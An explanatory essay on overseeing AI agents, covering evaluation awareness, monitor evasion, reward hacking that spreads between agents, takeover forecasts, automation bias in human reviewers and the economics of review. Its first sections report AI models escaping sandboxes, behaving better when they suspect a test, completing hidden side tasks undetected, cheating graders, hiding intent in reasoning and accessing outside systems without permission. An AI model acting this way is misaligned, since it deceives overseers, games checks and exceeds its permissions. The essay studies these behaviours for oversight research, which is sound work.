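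The low escape rate may also make Mythos 5.2 look safer than it is, because the model more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic looked for this awareness in its behavioural audits, using tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic didn't estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

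A rough calculation suggests that test awareness can't explain the whole improvement. Suppose Mythos 5.2 recognised the test in 43% of the sandbox scenarios and never escaped in those. Its escape rate in the rest would be 3.1% divided by 0.57, or 5.4%, which is far below the 21% for Mythos 5.1. This assumes that the audit's 43% figure also applies to the sandbox scenarios and that the tools found every case of awareness. If they missed many, the escape rate when the model doesn't recognise the test could be much higher.

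Better monitoring has so far roughly kept pace with models' ability to avoid it. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a second model, the monitor, noticing. With instructions tuned to bring out its best performance, Mythos Preview went undetected 15% of the time against the monitor that Anthropic used in April. Against the stronger monitor that Anthropic had installed by September, Mythos 5.1 went undetected 13.9% of the time when it reasoned in writing first and 22% when it didn't. Anthropic had to upgrade the monitor just to stay about level, so an employer can't assume that a monitor will work equally well on the next model.

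### Cheating that spreads between agents

Tests of a single agent can also miss behaviour that appears when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Agents were instructed not to tamper with tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent might write code that returned the wrong answer just for that test's input. In the team experiments, agents could also read a shared record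 of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted it.

The main results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, were:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat marked as accepted, then reversed after an audit | 68% |
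| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to copy, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. The 34% in the last row is hard to interpret because agents can cheat that often without seeing an example. But in other experiments, where Vaid changed only the label, most agents still copied a cheat marked as rejected.

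The behaviour also carried over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new agent for each job may therefore prevent much of the carry-over with little extra effort.

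Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see six neighbours' unlabelled code. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds without warnings, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. In the smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one.

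These results show that an agent's error rate when it works alone may not apply when it works in a team. If one refund agent closes a difficult complaint by falsely recording that the customer withdrew it, and the shop's software counts that as a success, other agents that read the record may do the same. The results are a poor guide to how often agents cheat in practice, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every problem had a test that honest work could not pass.

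The experiments also support the reply that training can help. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model Vaid tested. He cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

### Christiano's argument and a dissent

In three lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano said there was a high risk that AI would take control from humanity within three years, and some risk that it would happen in the next six to twelve months. Christiano is on the OpenAI Foundation's board and is a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, but he was speaking for himself and not for OpenAI.

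Christiano argues that developers reward models for high scores, and that models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment that supports this claim. Researchers used a monitor to read a model's reasoning and penalised signs of cheating. Under strong training, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intent. Christiano then argues that AI will soon automate AI research and become far more capable, while nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes.

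Christiano's main recent example is a 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and nobody noticed at first. He thinks the incident followed nearly the same sequence as an attempted takeover. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and were not trying to take full control.

Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he expects some precautions, but still considers it exceptionally high. He acknowledges that his estimate is a personal judgement, because no model or set of past cases can supply a number. He thinks developers should probably slow down now while they improve security and risk management.

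Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued against this kind of forecast in their 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology". They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. In their view, organisations won't let an AI system make important decisions until it has proved reliable at less important ones, and people would usually notice early if a system were pursuing the wrong goal, when it can do little damage. They also favour protections that don't depend on the model being aligned, such as restricting its access.

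The OpenAI incident is evidence against part of this argument, since the agents accessed systems without permission. Test awareness weakens another part, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could build a good record at low stakes. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a cheating agent is far less capable than one that could overpower governments, and we can't tell from the incident how likely the remaining steps are. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 also gives their side some support. Anthropic found the model getting around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of responses, in attempts to finish the user's task, and found no long-term strategic deception.

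Anthropic's "low" rating is compatible with Christiano's estimate, because it covers the company's present models under its present safeguards, while Christiano is mostly worried about their successors. Someone who accepted both would expect the rating to rise quickly as AI takes over more of the research. A disagreement between the two sides would have to be about whether training that reduces visible misbehaviour also reduces hidden misbehaviour. Observing the models' behaviour alone can't settle this.

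### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to answer that question by examining the calculations inside a model. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out, but this works only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. It took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A model might also be able to do simple sandbagging without writing out any reasoning.

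Vaid tried a small version of this approach on Llama-3.1-8B, a model whose internal activity anyone can inspect. He trained a simple detector, called a probe, to recognise the internal pattern that appears when someone tells the model that cheating is permitted. On a scale where 0 is the model working alone and 1 is the model with explicit permission, the model scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label. This fits the idea that acceptance works as permission, but the intervals around the two scores overlap, and the model is much smaller than the ones companies use as agents.

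Companies already use probes on much larger models to guard against misuse. The system card for Mythos 5.1 describes how Anthropic blocks harmful cybersecurity work on Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model. A probe reads the model's internal activity in all traffic and flags anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate model then examines the flagged traffic, and Anthropic uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. This system is meant to detect dangerous requests from users, which is a different task from detecting a model's hidden aims.

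A monitor that reads internal activity could also add to other safeguards against misaligned behaviour. If a monitor that reads written reasoning misses 20% of serious misbehaviour and one that reads internal activity misses half, the two together would miss 10%, provided their misses were unrelated. They may well be related, since a model that conceals its intentions from one monitor might also be harder for the other to read. A shop that rents a closed model can't inspect the model's internal activity, so it depends on the developer's monitors and its own limits on the agent's payments and access.

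## Testing whether people can still catch the errors

Human reviewers have an error rate too. The number to measure is the detection rate, the share of an agent's errors that the reviewer notices and stops. If an agent handles N tasks with an error rate of p, and the reviewer catches a share d of the errors, the number that get through is

N × p × (1 − d)

Suppose the shop's agent gets 5% of 200 refunds wrong each day and the clerk catches 80% of the errors, so two wrong refunds get through. A new model then cuts the error rate to 1%, but the clerk has grown used to correct work and catches only 10% of the errors. Now an average of 1.8 wrong refunds get through each day, so customers barely benefit even though the new model makes a fifth as many errors. A manager who tests only the agent will miss that the clerk is catching a smaller share of the errors.

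The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses skill and awareness, so the operator is least prepared when it matters most. Automation takes away the routine cases people used to practise on and leaves them the rare, hard ones. For example, a clerk who decides forty refunds a day learns what an honest complaint looks like, but if the clerk sees only the three that an agent couldn't resolve, the decisions are harder and the clerk has less experience to draw on.

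### Accepting wrong suggestions

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggestion supposedly made by a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

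Generative models can mislead trained users as well. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training about AI, and could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases if they wished. Some received correct advice, and others received advice with serious errors planted by the researchers. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the doctors with the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice raising the other group's scores.

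Small obstacles make the bias worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If a clerk can approve a refund with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the shop should expect more wrong approvals.

Other studies have found much weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample before they saw an AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, while correct advice fixed a wrong one in 29. The 7% understates the danger of a wrong suggestion, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four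 that did not. All four tested experts on their usual kind of work, whereas five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Expertise doesn't always prevent the bias, since the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work. But results vary enough that a shop can't assume a published detection rate applies to its clerks.

### Attention when errors are rare

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when nothing signals a fault. They gave 36 programmers six short tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Although the researchers told the programmers in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions, the programmers fixed only 28% of these faults in the first round of three tasks. After seeing their results, they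 fixed 51% in the second round. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In two other tasks, the checks failed and a comment explained why. Programmers caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after one of these visible failures, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and overall the programmers did no better after a visible failure than before one. The result is tentative, but it suggests that alertness can fade within a single task. Four of the six tasks contained a fault, so the study can't show how people perform when one case in a thousand is wrong.

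Some loss of attention is a sensible response to a better model. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who chooses how long to check each draft. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time needed to find it. The reviewer balances minutes of checking against the later cost of a missed error. In Lijo's example κ is five minutes, a repair takes ten minutes, and a missed error costs ten hours. The table works out the best choice at several error rates:

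| Model's error rate | Minutes of checking | Share of errors caught | Drafts still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

As the model improves, this reviewer spends less time checking, but the finished work contains just as many errors until they become too rare to be worth looking for. A falling detection rate therefore doesn't always mean the reviewer is careless. The harm comes from overestimating the model. If the true error rate is 10% and the reviewer believes it is 1%, the reviewer checks for less than a minute and 8.5% of drafts go out with errors, ten times as many as if the reviewer had known the true rate.

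Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer instead of people. The reviewer compared figures in AI-written briefs with company filings. When it had the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs.

### Approval fatigue and loss of skill

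People who approve a long series of small steps may stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, the experiment changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

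The testers had no files to lose, and Anthropic was making a case for replacing manual approval, so people working on their own projects may do better. The fall in the rate during a session is stronger evidence of fatigue than the low overall rate, because the setting was artificial throughout. But testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

Loss of skill is harder to demonstrate because it takes longer. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, and developers' accounts of losing touch with the code they review. Neither shows that a person catches fewer errors after a year of using AI. The study by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that a loss of skill would matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%,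 although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Pilots regularly fly without autopilot to keep their skills. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, proposes that people who supervise AI likewise do some of the work without it. This would also provide the missing measurement of their skills. If each clerk decided twenty refunds a month without AI, the shop could see whether their accuracy was falling.

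### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" through both approval fatigue and loss of skill. They add that developers may then treat careless approvals as evidence of good work and train on them. A later model could learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve quickly. This last step is plausible, but they don't show that it has happened.

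Their remedies change both the software and the clerk's job. For a difficult refund, the clerk could record their own decision before seeing the agent's, as the pathology experts did with their estimates. The software could group related actions into one batch and leave anything that needs no judgement to automatic checks. Managers could rotate clerks between tasks, enforce breaks, and stop rewarding them for the number of cases they approve. They could also watch for warning signs, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same.

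Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

- People will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. Agents also change faster than people can learn their habits.
- Better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but reply that explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust, and do nothing about an exhausting job.
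- Better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences works only if users judge the output well.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for the second reply. It reports user studies of a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The first reply is less convincing. The programmers who saw their results after three tasks nearly doubled their detection rate, so people may be able to adapt if somebody tells them what they missed, though in ordinary work nobody usually does.

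### Why attention becomes more expensive

An employer might try to keep reviewers attentive by paying for accuracy. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that this becomes more expensive as AI improves, and called the result the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a more general version, using a model in which the employer can't see a reviewer's effort and pays according to whether the final outputs are correct.

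A simplified version has only two choices, to check or not to check. Checking changes the result only when the AI has made an error, with probability p, and the reviewer catches it, with probability d. A reviewer who earns a bonus B for each correct output, and for whom checking takes effort worth k, will therefore check only if

B × p × d ≥ k

Suppose checking a refund takes effort worth 10 cents to the clerk and catches 80% of errors. If 5% of refunds have errors, the bonus for a correct refund must be at least $2.50 to make checking worth the clerk's effort. If only 0.1% have errors, the bonus must be at least $125, and the shop would owe it on nearly every refund, since nearly all of them are correct even without checking.

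Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule that bases pay only on accuracy, however elaborate, the amount needed grows without limit as errors become rarer, though it may grow more slowly than in this example. Their solution is to plant errors in a fixed share s of cases and pay a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. The condition becomes B × s × d ≥ k, which no longer depends on the AI's error rate. If the shop plants errors in 2% of refunds, a bonus of $6.25 is enough, and the bonuses cost an average of 10 cents a refund however good the agent becomes.

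The shop could also pay the clerk a bounty for each genuine error caught. If one refund in a thousand is wrong, the bounty would have to be $125, but with 200 refunds a day the shop would pay it only about once every six days. However, someone would have to confirm each error, and the clerk's reward would depend heavily on luck.

In the model, reviewers care only about money and effort, while real clerks may also take pride in their work or fear losing their jobs. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, warns that professional norms alone won't keep reviewers attentive when AI rarely fails. It says an employer may rationally respond by delaying better AI, accepting occasional failures without review, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

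A more attractive option is an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people made less effort when an AI's prediction was confident. The best policy in the study was to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones. This policy again depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its errors.

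### Whether fewer approvals mean worse oversight

In Anthropic's February data, experienced users of its programming agent approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often. This could be a better form of oversight. Anthropic argues that people don't need to approve every action if they can step in when it matters. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

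The evidence for this interpretation is limited. The Decoder considers the rise in interruptions small, and Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The interruption rate also doesn't measure what share of harmful actions users catch, since a user who interrupts 9% of turns might be stopping most of them or hardly any.

Anthropic's August figures are a better guide to where people pay attention. Users approved 97% of requests to carry out single actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions altogether or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. If manual approval catches only about one dangerous command in seven, these users may have lost little protection.

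However, Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with agents and the ability to find faults, although programming skill did help. Oversight can therefore still be good with fewer approvals when users know the work well, pay attention to the plan, and have something else to check the individual actions.

### Using AI to review AI

For most subscribers to Anthropic's programming agent, another model now examines potentially harmful actions before the agent carries them out. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, this automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not fall as sessions grew longer.

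The check did less well on an earlier set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. In August, after months of improvements to the check, Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

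A tired human approver also added little in the experiment. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Requiring approval from both the check and a tester would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. Six refusals are too few for a firm conclusion, but the commands that got past the model seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

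AI reviewers also have something like automation bias. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. But suppressing the influence of earlier claims could also remove helpful corrections. Anthropic shows its automatic check only the user's messages and an AI agent's actions. The check performed worse when it could also read the agent's explanations and the results of those actions.

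Hiding explanations won't help if both models misunderstand the same thing. Suppose the returns policy allows 30 days from purchase, but the shop's agent counts from delivery. A reviewer built on the same model may well make the same mistake and approve a late refund. An AI reviewer is more useful when it can check the work against something outside both models, such as the amount in the order record. The shop can measure how often the reviewer misses the agent's errors by testing it on a set of real past errors.

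### How to run a planted-error test

The same test works for a clerk, an AI reviewer, or the two together:

1. Collect realistic errors. The best are mistakes the agent really made and somebody later corrected. The shop can create more by changing one detail of a correct case, such as the date or the amount. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), which planted bugs in AI-written code for 917 students, the bugs were typically small changes of this kind, and most resembled plausible near misses.
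2. Mix them into the normal queue. Clerks should know that the shop plants errors but not which cases contain them. The software has to block the payment if a clerk approves one.
3. Record whether the clerk caught each error, how long the review took and how far into the shift it came. Count the correct refunds that the clerk stopped as well, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. On 10,000 ordinary actions, Anthropic's automatic check wrongly blocked 0.4%.
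4. Calculate the detection rate and its uncertainty. At four planted errors a day, the shop has 40 results after ten working days. If clerks caught 30, the rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 86%. With 150 caught out of 200, the interval narrows to about 69% to 80%.
5. Repeat the test with each new model. Include some of the old errors for comparison and new ones taken from the new model's own mistakes, which may be harder to spot.

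Planting errors changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. If the agent gets one refund in a thousand wrong and the shop plants errors in another 2%, the clerk meets about 21 times as many errors as before. The clerk will probably be more alert, so the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues. The shop should also calculate a separate catch rate for errors that follow a long run of correct refunds, since alertness may fade quickly after a visible failure.

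Asking clerks how confident they are can't replace the test. In the programming study, people were about as confident when they had missed the silent fault as when they had fixed it. Time was more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. A sharp fall in review time after a model change is therefore a reason to repeat the test early.

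When people review only flagged cases, the shop should measure how long they take to stop a wrong payment, since noticing it after the money has gone doesn't prevent the loss. It can plant a fault in a copy of the live system and check whether the alarm goes off and whether the clerk understands it and can stop the payment in time.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data to evaluate staff. The bonuses proposed by Yin and colleagues would tie a clerk's pay to the results. A shop that uses these bonuses should tell clerks before the test begins, and check that they haven't learned to recognise the planted cases.

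## Working out whether a task still needs review

A manager who has estimated an agent's error rate and tested how many of its errors a reviewer catches can compare the value of a review with its cost. Reviewing a task pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the agent makes an error, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, L is the loss from an error that gets through, and c is the cost of one review.

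Suppose the shop's agent now settles disputes with suppliers. It makes an error in 5% of them, and an uncaught error costs $2,000. A clerk who spends an hour reviewing a case, at a cost of $40, catches 80% of the errors. Each review prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × $2,000, or $80, so the shop should keep reviewing. Then a better model cuts the error rate to 0.5%. A review now prevents an average loss of only $8 and still costs $40, so the shop should stop.

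The shop then lets the new model negotiate supply contracts, where an error costs $50,000. Contracts are harder to check, so the clerk catches only half of the errors and a review costs $100. If the error rate is still 0.5%, each review prevents an average loss of $125, so the shop should resume reviews. Although the agent makes a tenth as many errors as it once did, each error now costs enough to justify spending more on a review than before.

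The break-even error rate is c / (d × L), which is 2.5% for the disputes and 0.4% for the contracts. Above that rate, review saves more than it costs. The shop should leave out of L whatever it would spend on fixing an error even if the clerk caught it, and add to c the cost of delays and of correct work that the clerk wrongly stops.

The rule tests whether one kind of review is worth its cost, not whether the work is safe without review. If a bored clerk catches only 10% of the errors in the original disputes, each review costs $40 and prevents a loss of only $10, so it isn't worth doing. But the agent's errors still cost the shop nearly $100 a case, so the shop needs a better check or a different agent.

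A shorter review can also be worth its cost when a full one isn't. At an error rate of 2%, an hour of the clerk's review prevents a loss of $32, which is less than the hour costs. If the chance of finding an error follows the curve in Lijo's model of checking, 15 minutes would catch about a third of the errors. That would prevent a loss of about $13 and cost $10. A clerk who knows where errors usually occur could catch more in that time.

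The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment made roughly this calculation. Each of its nine lookups was said to take 3 minutes, and a missed error was said to waste 10 hours, so checking everything saved time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs had an error. When Lijo truthfully told the reviewer that the error rate was 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of the briefs. At 10% and above, it checked everything. It almost never did a partial check, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

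### What it costs to check AI's work

Checking can take up much of the time that AI saves. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 220 of its office tasks. On average, a professional took 404 minutes ($361) to do a task and 109 minutes ($86) to assess a model's version. GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times as fast as the professional. But a professional who reviewed that version, and redid the task unless the model's work was better than a person's, would finish only 1.12 times as fast as one working without AI. Letting the model make repeated attempts raised the figure to 1.39. Using the older GPT-4o in this way would have taken longer than working without AI.

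A better model can't raise this figure indefinitely. Lijo calculates that even if every GPT-5 deliverable were acceptable, a 109-minute review would limit the speed-up to about 3.6 times. The benchmark's graders may have been slower than a manager who knows the client, but the limit explains why employers want to drop review as models improve and review takes up most of the time spent on a task.

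In GDPval, experts rated about 3% of the GPT-5 deliverables that lost to the human work as catastrophic, for instance because they gave a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 beat the human work on 39% of tasks, so these catastrophic deliverables made up at most about 1.8% of the total. At that rate, an $86 review that caught 80% of them would pay for itself if each catastrophe cost more than about $6,000, even if the review caught nothing else.

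Scientists report a similar burden. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites a survey in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the savings checking its output. The burden also depends on whether a computer can do the checking. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that routine work a computer can check takes a roughly fixed amount of human effort, however large the job. When a computer can't check the work, human review grows in proportion to the job. An employer who gives agents longer reports to write should therefore expect c to rise along with L. Yin and colleagues showed that paying reviewers to stay attentive raises c further as errors become rarer.

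AI reviewers are cheaper than people, but they can still cost a lot compared with producing the work. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that checking every step of a coding agent's work with AI multiplied the total cost by 2.1 to 3.9. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of AI-written misinformation, the cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, while checking it with an AI agent cost more than 20 cents. A stronger reviewer isn't always worth its price. In *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), using a larger model to verify answers was good value on easier science questions but had no clear benefit on medical ones.

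Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make the gap between these costs the centre of an economic theory. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls in proportion as computing power grows. The cost of verifying it is

w × t / S

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time before the result shows whether the work was right, and S is the expert's experience. A programmer may learn of an error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years. Computing power isn't in this formula, so doubling it halves the cost of automation and leaves the cost of verification unchanged. Catalini and colleagues conclude that a growing share of work will be cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and that companies will automate much of it anyway. Experienced reviewers may become scarcer too, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that agents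 take over.

In the model, unverified work by agents is assumed to produce no value, which is too pessimistic for routine tasks. With an error rate of 0.5%, errors in the shop's unreviewed disputes would cost an average of $10 per dispute, which the shop could easily accept. The assumption is more reasonable for the contracts, where the average loss would be $250 and an error might stay hidden for years.

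In June 2025, a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output of code changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of its developers. After ten months, output per engineer had nearly doubled, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the rates at which engineers later reversed or fixed changes stayed flat. Much of the lost human review may have been catching little, or these rates may miss slower harm, such as code that works but is hard to maintain.

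### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

If an agent's confidence is well calibrated, the shop can apply the rule to each case instead of to the average. The break-even error rate for the original disputes is 2.5%, so the clerk should review every dispute on which the agent is less than 97.5% confident.

Suppose the agent settles 1,000 disputes and gets 50 wrong:

| Agent's confidence | Disputes | Errors | Loss prevented by review | Cost of review |
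|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | 7 | $11,200 | $28,000 |
| 95% | 200 | 10 | $16,000 | $8,000 |
| 67% | 100 | 33 | $52,800 | $4,000 |

Reviewing all 1,000 disputes costs $40,000 and prevents $80,000 of losses, a net gain of $40,000. Reviewing only the 300 less certain ones costs $12,000 and prevents $68,800, a net gain of $56,800, but about 16 errors get through instead of 10. Catching the extra errors would cost the shop about $5,000 each, more than twice what it loses on each one.

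The saving disappears if the agent is overconfident. If 4% of the disputes it marked as 99% certain were wrong, reviewing each one would prevent a loss of $64 on average, and the clerk should review them all. The shop therefore has to measure the error rate among confident cases separately.

Achim's model of scientific publishing shows why a clerk can go wrong by skipping cases that look well prepared. In the model, a journal editor can see how ambitious a paper is but not how good it is. When ambitious papers take a lot of effort to produce, weak researchers find it hard to imitate strong ones. As the effort falls, imitation becomes easier, and the editor spends more of the reviewers' time on weak work. Reviewers then achieve less and volunteer less often. Beyond some point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even though the editor makes the best possible choices.

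This doesn't happen in the model if the editor can observe quality directly. Achim also cites evidence that papers written with AI's help were less likely to be published when their writing was more sophisticated, while the reverse was true of papers written without AI. The shop should likewise choose cases by facts the agent can't embellish, such as the amount in dispute or the supplier's history.

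### Where the rule fails

The rule treats one loss of $1 million as equal to a thousand losses of $1,000. A shop might absorb the small losses over several years, while the large one could close it. The shop would also be guessing at p for a very rare disaster. For a catastrophic or irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of the supplier accounts, the shop should block the action or require approval regardless of the calculated result.

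Errors that the agent and the clerk share cause a similar problem. If both misread a new clause, d is zero for every dispute the clause affects, even if d averages 80% overall. Catalini and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, using AI to verify AI creates false confidence.

The rule also gives the wrong answer if L leaves out harm to other people. When the agent wrongly rejects a small supplier's claim for $20,000, the supplier loses the money and the shop may gain. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that people who don't check AI output often pass the burden on to its recipients, such as judges, teachers and clients. In a survey of code reviewers for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% described low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a problem, and 25.9% called them a major problem.

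Employees can face the same mismatch with their employer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to give a task to AI and how carefully to check the result. The worker does the checking but bears only part of the loss from a mistake. Suppose a $2,000 error costs the shop's clerk the equivalent of $500 in lost bonus and reputation. In the original disputes, a review is then worth $80 to the shop but only $20 to the clerk, who will skip it if it takes $40 of effort. Huang and colleagues prove that a very small difference in checking skill can determine whether even a fully rational worker reviews carefully or not at all.

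An organisation sometimes owes people a decision made by a person. European Union data-protection law, for example, gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A refusal of credit might qualify, though a decision about a refund for a kettle is unlikely to. Where the right applies, the organisation has to provide a real human decision even if the reviewer would never find an error.

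### How much evidence a low error rate needs

Before the shop stops reviewing, it needs evidence that the error rate is below the break-even rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting n independent cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If reviewers check n cases and find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the AI's error rate is about 3/n. A limit of 1% therefore requires 300 cases without an error, and a limit of 0.1% requires 3,000.

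A single error makes the test much longer. One error in 3,000 cases raises the upper limit to about 0.16%, and the shop would need about 4,700 cases with only that one error to bring it back to 0.1%. An agent's true error rate also has to be far below 0.1% for it to have a good chance of passing. At 0.05%, it has a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error, and at 0.01% the chance is 74%.

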